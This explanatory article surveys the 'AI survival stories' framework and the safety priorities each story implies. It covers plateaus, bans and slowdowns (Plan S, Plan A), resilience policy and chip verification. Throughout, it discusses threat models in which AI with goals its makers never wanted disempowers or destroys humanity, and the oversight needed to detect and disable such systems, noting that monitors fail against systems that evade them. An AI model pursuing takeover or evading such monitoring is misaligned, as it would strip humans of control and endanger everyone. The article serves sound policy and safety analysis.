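# How different AI survival stories recommend different safety priorities

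## The four survival stories and how they bear on what to do

A survival story describes how humanity survives the threat from advanced artificial intelligence. The term comes from *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 article by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, which distinguishes four such stories. In the first, AI stops getting more capable because the science proves too hard. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful AI has goals that leave people alive. In the fourth, some systems have goals that would not, but people catch and disable them. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity has reason to work on different things from someone who expects good monitoring to do it, and some of that work conflicts.

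### The argument and the four ways out of it

The survival stories respond to an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Together, the premises imply that AI systems will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them. Each survival story gives a reason for doing so.

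Two of the stories reject the first premise. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, researchers could build such systems, but humanity bans the work that would lead to them. If progress stalled for lack of money, or because norms among researchers turned against it, the case could count as either kind of plateau, and Cappelen and colleagues leave that choice to the reader.

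The remaining stories accept that extremely powerful AI arrives but reject the second premise. In *alignment*, such AI spares humanity because destroying it would not serve the AI's goals. The AI need not be morally perfect or even like people. It could be devoted to obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space, as long as it had no reason to get rid of humans along the way. ("Alignment" is also the name of the research that tries to give AI such goals.) In *oversight*, some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but humans reliably detect them and shut them down.

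The survival stories grew out of an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who claimed in 2024 that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will have goals its makers never wanted, that this AI will try to take over, and that it will succeed. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that negating any one of these premises produces a survival story. Negating the first gives a technical plateau, in which people are never able to build such AI. Negating the second gives a cultural plateau, in which they could build it but don't. They say they add fuller challenges to each story, a way of estimating the chance of destruction, and an analysis of how different stories call for different policies.

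Their article appeared in June 2025 in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI*, an open-access journal. *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* (Löhr, 2025) lists four replies, all from that December. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) argues that the article does not show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred ask whether the upheaval from rapid automation could lead to a ban. Dung questions whether the list of stories is complete, and Vredenburgh questions what the article counts as survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered all four in the same volume.

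### What counts as survival

"Destroy humanity" covers more than killing everyone. Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as failures to survive:

- extinction, in which no humans are left;
- near-extinction, in which the human population falls drastically and stays low over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own future.

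A fourth outcome, which they call loss of control, counts as survival as long as humans otherwise flourish. In this outcome, AI systems hold political power over humanity, but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Some readers will find this definition of survival generous. The article treats as uncertain a neighbouring case in which AI takes over the Earth and keeps humans in something like a wildlife refuge. According to a footnote, this would not fully count as survival on some definitions, since the refuge might severely restrict human autonomy.

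The definition also counts humanity as having survived an AI disaster that killed millions, though the authors would call it a catastrophe. They tell readers who care more about catastrophes of that size to substitute their own threshold, and they think the arguments still apply.

Vredenburgh argues that competition with AI over resources could leave people alive and free to choose, but with so little that average wellbeing falls to an unacceptably low level. She would put that alongside extinction and loss of autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition leaves out such a world, but they doubt the omission matters much, because they see no reason why AI systems that wanted resources badly enough to push humans down to subsistence would stop there. They also describe their scheme as conceptual engineering, meaning that they chose the definitions for their usefulness and do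 not claim to have found the one correct meaning of "existential risk". That seems reasonable, but the choice of definition affects priorities, because someone who regards AI government as a disaster in itself will ask more of alignment research than someone who could live under it.

"Extremely powerful" is defined in terms of "survival", so an AI is extremely powerful if it has the capabilities needed to bring about extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. It doesn't have to reach any particular level of intelligence. A single system far cleverer than any human would qualify, but so might millions of roughly human-level systems running weapons and large parts of the economy. An AI that a terrorist group could use to destroy humanity also qualifies, even if it has no goals of its own, so a technical plateau has to rule it out as well. Nor does the harm have to be fast. Cappelen and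 colleagues consider relatively weak AI systems that bring humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, and they deny that this would be a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough to do it.

The last part of the definition refers to a period of a few thousand years. On this scale, a scientific barrier that is overcome after fifty years or a ban that lapses after two generations is only a delay. The authors say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but they define survival stories by the longer one.

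### Four layers, each behind the last

The four stories act as layers of protection, in what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but humanity survives if any one layer blocks the danger.

A woman leaving work late on a winter night plans to take the last train. If it doesn't run, she can try the night bus, then a taxi, then a nearby colleague's sofa. She spends the night outdoors only if all four fail.

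Now suppose she wants to know how much protection the taxi gives her. She has to estimate her chance of finding one given that the train and the bus have both failed, because that is the only time she needs one. That chance is lower than on an ordinary evening, because the train and the bus tend to fail together on nights of heavy snow, when taxis are scarce and everybody else is looking for one.

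Cappelen and colleagues assess each survival story on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They ask how likely a ban is if there is no scientific barrier to extremely powerful AI, how likely alignment is if there is also no ban, and how likely oversight is if such AI exists and has dangerous goals. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. These assumptions affect which safety work is useful. A monitoring tool that works only on systems that don't try to evade it would add little to oversight as a last layer, because that layer comes into play only when alignment has failed.

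Four layers of safety can offer less protection than their number suggests, because a single cause can make several fail at once. The Swiss cheese model is reassuring only to the extent that the holes in its layers are independent. In the paper's example, strategic conflict between AI systems and humans makes the systems both less likely to have harmless goals and harder to control.

Thinking in layers also shows that when two survival stories both apply, the choice of which one to credit doesn't change the chance of survival. For example, humanity might ban a kind of AI that was never possible to build, which could be called either a technical or a cultural plateau.

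Dung questions whether the four stories cover every way humanity could survive. He imagines a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. There are no bans, the systems' goals are not safe, and no human can disable them. The original article treats this as a limiting case of oversight, which Dung finds a stretch. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they are happy to add it as a fifth story and never thought their division was the only correct one. They still believe that the four stories, with oversight read broadly, capture most of the plausible ways in which humanity survives.

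### From stories to priorities

Each story comes with its own recommendation, and the article draws them out one at a time.

| Survival story | Premise it denies | What to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI will become extremely powerful | The lesser harms of limited AI, such as malfunctions and misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | AI will become extremely powerful | Using AI accidents, when they happen, to win a ban |
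| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Aligning AI, and cooperating with it |
| Oversight | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Tools that detect and disable dangerous AI |

Cappelen and colleagues say that the best strategy depends on how likely each story is and on how far human action can change that likelihood. At one point they say only that it depends on which story is most plausible, but picking the likeliest story and following its row would leave out the second factor.

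The survival story most likely to come true may not be the one most worth working on. In a technical plateau, for example, a natural barrier prevents extremely powerful AI, and nothing anyone does affects whether that barrier exists. Someone fairly confident of a plateau could still sensibly spend her career on one of the other stories, as insurance against being wrong.

In a footnote near the end of the article, the authors suggest that the probability of doom given that humanity adopts a particular strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the plain probability of doom. Two people could agree that the plain probability is one in five and still disagree completely about what to do, because one thinks more money for monitoring would halve the risk and the other thinks it would barely change it. Estimating a strategy's effect on the total risk also accounts for its side effects.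 Work that strengthens one layer may weaken another, and counting only its benefits within its own story would miss that.

### A ban and a slowdown

The table leaves out the distinction between a ban on AI development and a slowdown, and much of the disagreement about priorities depends on it. A ban is meant to last indefinitely, while a slowdown is meant to last only until safety work has had time to catch up. A slowdown can be anything from a lower pace of development to a complete pause.

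A cultural plateau requires a ban on AI research. Since the ban has to protect humanity for thousands of years, Cappelen and colleagues say it must be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties keep to it without having to be persuaded again every decade. It must also hold everywhere. In their reply to Sterri and Skjelbred, they doubt that unrest over lost jobs would produce such a durable ban. They think such unrest has mostly led to delays, and that a ban workers forced through in Europe might leave the United States and China free to continue. Their one encouraging example is New Jersey, where a law that grew out of worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But that law covers only one state, and an AI research ban limited to one state would protect nobody.

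A slowdown cannot save humanity by itself in any of the four stories. When it ends, AI progress resumes, and the first premise of the argument is as much of a threat as before. A slowdown helps mainly through what people do with the extra time. If alignment researchers use five extra years to learn how to shape an AI's goals, or engineers use them to build better monitoring, the slowdown has raised the chances that alignment or oversight will save humanity. According to the article, a slowdown also has a benefit if every story is going to fail, because delaying extremely powerful AI gives people more years before the end.

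In practice, a pause that nobody ever lifts becomes a ban, and a ban that collapses after ten years has worked as a slowdown, even if it was meant to be permanent. The two still need different evidence to support them. The case for a ban depends on whether governments can keep it in place everywhere for a very long time, regardless of progress in alignment research, while the case for a slowdown depends almost entirely on whether researchers can make that progress while the most capable systems are on hold.

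## The technical plateau view: put the harms of limited AI first

If a technical plateau is coming, there will be no extremely powerful AI for a ban or slowdown to prevent, and money spent on containing it would be wasted. Malfunctions and misinformation would deserve attention instead. Cappelen and colleagues add the danger that people become so dependent on AI that they can no longer manage without it.

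Even if AI progress plateaus, limited AI could still help someone kill a hundred thousand people or help a government watch all its citizens. People who expect a plateau therefore have plenty of safety work to do. They object that work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) draws people, money and political attention away from these harms.

### Capability without power

The fullest case for these priorities is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, has to rise too. An AI might write a flawless plan for running an electricity grid and still have no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor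 recommend roughly the same priorities as the plateau view without predicting a plateau, so those priorities could still hold if there is no scientific barrier to AI progress.

Their reasoning starts from the delay between a new capability and its effects. Companies have to turn AI methods into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line. Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly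 predicting what the doctor already knew.

Many of the limits on AI's power therefore lie outside the AI, in law, habit and the need for real-world testing, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this is why recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, plays such a small part in the argument. The same limits give people many chances to intervene after a model exists.

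Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences belong at the point of use. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the rest of the scheme is in the fraudster's own software. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely largely on the same sort of defence against an AI with harmful goals of its own.

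They exclude military AI from the analysis, saying it needs a separate and deeper treatment. This gap matters because armies may give machines power on purpose, and some of the outside limits that slow hospitals and banks may be weaker for armies.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor call their overall strategy resilience, which means acting before a shock to make harm from it less likely and less severe. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run).

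They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce. The knowledge to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people to maintain the same restriction. Successful enforcement would also create new dangers. If most software relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect all the software that used it at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had counted on keeping models secret would also be badly prepared for a leak.

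Concentrated power is one of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid, along with inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. Controlling a superintelligence would call for central authority over AI, but protecting people from companies, governments and criminals that use AI for their own ends often calls for spreading the technology more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor think this conflict is inescapable and that compromise won't resolve it.

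Much of their programme avoids the conflict, however. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns into:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

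The fourth group includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators in place of one. These would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and staying ready to change course. That is sensible for most of the list, but being ready to change course offers little protection with open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

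### The cost in money and freedom

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's new and unpredictable dangers justified unusual state powers. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

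They use nuclear weapons to show how much effort such control takes. Nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think rivals, especially states, can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and might end up controlling what researchers may publish. Since AI won't be the last technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, they expect governments to keep such powers after the original emergency ends.

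American history partly supports them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The federal government also put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the encryption restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. However, Kapoor and Narayanan also note that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

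Their 2025 essay adds an objection of principle, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. To someone confident in a plateau, a ban on advanced AI research clearly violates this principle, because it takes a freedom from everybody only to protect them from something that can't exist.

Supporters of this view would instead fund defenses that are useful however capable AI eventually becomes. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often can't afford good computer security, so the money would pay experts to attack their systems with AI and fix the weaknesses they find. To guard against biological attacks, supporters want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

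But resilience is slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected it because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can issue an order to a few companies. They also concede that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. If their own estimate is right and restrictions gain only a few months, a slow-moving government will need those months. Their argument is therefore much stronger against permanent controls than against a short delay in releasing a dangerous model.

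### "Never" and "not with language models"

Some people who doubt that AI will become extremely powerful expect a lasting scientific limit. One argument, which Cappelen and colleagues credit to a discussion by the philosopher David Chalmers, is that intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. If so, "more intelligent than any human" may not describe anything. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

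Even if that is right, it doesn't establish a plateau. Cappelen and colleagues point out that we can imagine a mind with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster. A technical plateau would also have to rule out the threat from millions of roughly human-level systems, which doesn't depend on superintelligence.

Other sceptics claim only that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, won't reach human-level intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues cite Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, as a prominent defender of the view that making language models bigger can't give them the ability to plan. On this view, human-level AI needs a new kind of architecture. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. Cappelen and colleagues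 suggest that such objections matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

Someone who holds the weaker view still has reason to prepare for extremely powerful AI. She should expect it to arrive by an unknown method at an unknown date, and wrongly assuming a plateau could be fatal. It makes sense for her to favour preparations that would stay useful through a long wait and a change of technology, such as incident reporting, secure power grids and officials who understand AI. Burdensome emergency restrictions are less suitable, because the public would have to live with them until the danger arrived and would probably tire of them first. Safety tools built around the inner workings of language models might be useless on whatever replaces them. Research that doesn't depend on a particular design is a better choice, and she has reason to start it early, since a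 new architecture could leave little time between the breakthrough and the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this weaker view than their reputation suggests. They say they do not know what will follow the world they describe. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them, but he objects to drastic policy.

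Narayanan's position on self-improvement may also have softened. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the outside bottlenecks would remain. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. If self-improvement could overturn the framework, someone has to watch for it. He and Kapoor have planned to turn HAL, their leaderboard for AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform real-world work.

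### Whether progress is levelling off

The main measurements from 2026 show no plateau so far. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so an apparent plateau beyond that point might only mean that the tasks were too easy to measure further progress.

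The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch had measured since September 2024. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index.

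The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was about 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower score can be compared with the one from March, and it is a gain of about 62 percentage points in six months. AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

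Sceptics reply that such scores measure the wrong thing. In September, Marcus disputed that Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence, the newspaper Expansión reported. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, because each one looks like the top of the mountain until somebody reaches it. An August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. The study behind it, by Kirgis and colleagues, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The evidence is thin, because the study covers only two cases and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, but its tasks are closer to real work than a benchmark is.

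Trends in AI progress cannot settle whether a technical plateau exists, because the claim covers thousands of years. Continued progress rules out only the limits that AI has already passed. A stall would also prove little, since neural networks spent decades out of favor before becoming the basis of modern AI. Anyone confident in a permanent limit would need to explain why no method could ever get past it.

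Given these measurements, someone who believes AI will plateau should want a larger budget for resilience, and should want it sooner. Any ceiling lies above what AI can already do, and systems below it can cause more damage than those of a few years ago.

### Slow damage from limited AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the plateau view's assumption that limited AI can do only limited harm. She contrasts decisive risk, where a sudden catastrophe destroys humanity or ruins its prospects, with accumulative risk, where smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

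She explains the process through systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one place spreads through the connections, other parts amplify it, and at some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. In her example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. This thought experiment shows how a collapse could happen without a superintelligence, but not how likely such a collapse is. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of her concern about social damage but doubt that it would be existential.

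Vredenburgh uses this idea to criticize the four-story scheme. She argues that if risk can build up in this way, reaching a technical plateau doesn't make humanity safe. She compares it to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still looked sturdy. Eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could spread from bank to bank.

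Central banks use stress tests, in which they model a sudden shock and check whether banks could still meet their capital and liquidity requirements. Vredenburgh wants comparable methods for measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Such a test might simulate a week-long failure of one widely used model to see whether hospitals, payment systems and the electricity grid could all cope at the same time. Regulators who each oversee one sector could miss the danger, because it lies partly in the connections between sectors. Tests like these would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, which relies heavily on sector-by-sector rules.

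Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that their definition covers this case, since it counts AI that causes extinction slowly as extremely powerful. This resolves the objection but makes a plateau much harder to recognise. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, people would still have to find out whether existing systems could wear down their institutions over centuries. Benchmarks can't measure this, so even someone sure that progress will stop needs the stress tests.

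## The restraint view: build the means to ban or slow AI development

If science sets no ceiling on AI, people could still refuse to build extremely powerful systems, or build them more slowly. The case for getting ready to do so is short. Making each new level of AI safe takes time, and a society with no way to hold back the next level will get it whether or not the safety work is done. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is blunt about the alternative. Anyone who admits that humanity might have to slow down to survive, but opposes every way of doing so, is planning to die in those cases. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes for himself.)

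A lasting ban would also spare people two hard technical problems because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, nobody has to align or monitor a system that doesn't exist. The difficulty is political instead, and much of the work is making a political decision enforceable.

### What a lasting ban has to do

Inspectors can enforce a ban only if they can tell what it covers. Cappelen and colleagues consider three options. Humanity could keep AI at roughly today's level and forbid anything stronger, but it's hard to say where today's level ends. It could forbid all machine learning, on the theory that the danger comes from optimisation algorithms, which every machine-learning system uses. Or it could outlaw artificial computation, including programming languages. The bans that are easier to define would also prohibit more useful technology. A ban on machine learning would eliminate spam filters,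 and a ban on computation would end most of modern life.

Governments could avoid this trade-off by regulating chips. Training a large model takes specialised chips that are scarce and extremely hard to make, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Governments could restrict how buyers use these chips, or forbid factories to make the most powerful ones, while leaving smaller research projects alone.

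The parties also need a reason to keep the ban when they could gain by cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem among companies. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Governments face the same temptation. Suppose a government expects to gain ten times as much from a successful secret project as it would lose by getting caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. If success would bring lasting dominance over every rival, the chance has to be higher still. Good inspection also reassures governments that would rather comply but might cheat if they thought a rival was cheating.

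A ban will also become less feasible as people build AI into their work, their private lives and the economy, because they will find it harder to refuse the next version. Cappelen and colleagues use the term "points of no return" for this. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to seek it early, before the public has much to give up. Cappelen and colleagues think a taboo like the one against human cloning might help in the long run, because it can restrain people whom no inspector is watching.

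### Three routes to a ban

A ban can happen only if the people in charge believe that AI is extremely dangerous, decide that the danger outweighs the benefits, and manage to act together. Cappelen and colleagues see three ways this could happen.

After a long public debate, the major governments might agree that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build, much as earlier generations came to reject chattel slavery. They could act on moral grounds, or out of self-interest if leaders saw that AI threatened an order that favours them. Advocates of a ban can appeal to both motives, but leaders who ban AI to protect their own position would have little reason to lift the ban later, even if AI became safe.

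In the second route, AI systems persuade humanity to adopt a ban. Cappelen and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that AI systems won't want to improve themselves, so they might press for a ban. This route suggests little practical work, because an AI persuasive enough to change the policy of every major government is already the sort of system a ban should prevent, and governments would have good reason to distrust its advice.

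The third route is an accident frightening enough to make governments act. Any of the three could open suddenly and leave little time to negotiate, so supporters of restraint have begun drafting agreements before anyone is ready to sign them.

### Plan S: stop until alignment is solved

The most complete draft agreement for halting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Other writers call the proposal Plan S.

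The draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

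A limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI and research that would help people evade inspection. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the agreement hold.

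Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Outside monitored buildings, no one could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and informers. To police research, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This would be manageable if the paper is right that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger action to disrupt a project that continued.

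The halt would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. So even Plan S is a very long slowdown with no fixed end, not the kind of ban that a cultural plateau needs.

One weakness is that a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run, because the chips would still exist. Scrapping the chips and the factories might give the other countries a decade's warning. Scher and colleagues left both in place to make the deal easier to accept, and they admit that the political will for even this version is missing.

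### Plan A: climb slowly, together

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would rather control the growth of AI capabilities than stop it. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a US–China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not claim that it will happen.

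In 2029 the two countries agree to stop training new models, but people keep using existing ones. Most other countries join by 2030. Training then resumes under a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same rate until AI matches the best human experts, around 2035. They keep the limit there for several years while enormous numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

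Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would check each other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The scenario projects that the search will find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. By its calculations, a country secretly using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to set off rapid recursive self-improvement, which largely determines how long the deal can safely last.

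The AI Futures Project also wants companies to publish all their AI research, so that every government can see what the others are doing. If the deal breaks down, a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction should keep either side from racing ahead. China would put its new data centres in Canada and America would put its new ones in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them. The owner would destroy its chips before letting the rival take them. Software in the chips would also let either government stop them from running.

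The limit ends when people are very sure that their AI systems are aligned. In the scenario, this happens in 2040, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the work took that long. Humans would then give AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons and keep ordinary policy for themselves. Someone who regards AI government as a disaster would find this a strange goal for a restraint plan.

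*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no real procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because someone must decide when to raise the ceiling, and approving the next step is harder than forbidding it. Carlsmith expects that countries would struggle to judge the safety of one another's systems without revealing valuable secrets. Publishing all research solves that problem, but two governments with the same evidence can still disagree about whether it's safe to go on. Refusing would be difficult too, because the economy would depend on AI. By 2035 in the scenario, AI does about 85 per cent of the work in the economy, according to a Japanese summary by ITmedia.

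### Whether to publish the research or forbid it

The main reason to prefer Plan A is that treaties fall apart. Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If an AI deal will probably collapse too, people should use the time to make progress on alignment, and AI systems as good as the best experts could do far more of that research than humans can alone. Someone who thinks the deal could hold for decades, or that such systems would themselves be dangerous, should prefer Plan S. In comments on the announcement, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

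Plan A's openness also has a drawback. Carlsmith notes that governments can restrict chips much more easily than ideas, and that every algorithmic improvement makes the chips outside an agreement more dangerous if their owners know about it. If companies must publish their methods, those owners will know. Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms, but whatever researchers find will be available to whoever holds the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips.

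One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learn. China and the United States would also place officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would happen if those laboratories discovered a way to build superintelligence on a few chips, since both governments would then know the method and either could use it secretly. The first commenter replied that this would still be better than publishing the method, but would probably lead to extinction within three years.

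Neither policy would work after such a discovery. Secrecy keeps the method from terrorists and small companies, while publication at least warns everyone of the problem. Someone who expects efficient algorithms soon has good reason to favour Plan S's limits on research, even though they restrict free inquiry.

### What to build before anyone agrees to stop

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, from employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, Willison (2026) reported. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according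 to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which it says the world lacks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories fear that competition will push companies to automate AI research faster than anyone can make it safe. Their request is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, which means creating the option to stop even if nobody ends up using it.

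Verification comes first because governments won't sign a deal they can't check, and the tools take time to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to track chips. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Devices on the chips could instead report their location remotely, which would require fewer visits but more engineering. Governments also have to know what the chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a data centre is only running existing models, not training new ones, as the first stage of Plan A requires.

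Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its harms, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they still recommend preparing for one. The full report from their think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes test sites for verification hardware, prize competitions and a data centre built so that outsiders can check everything it does. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without those countries' cooperation, which would be useful even if negotiations failed.

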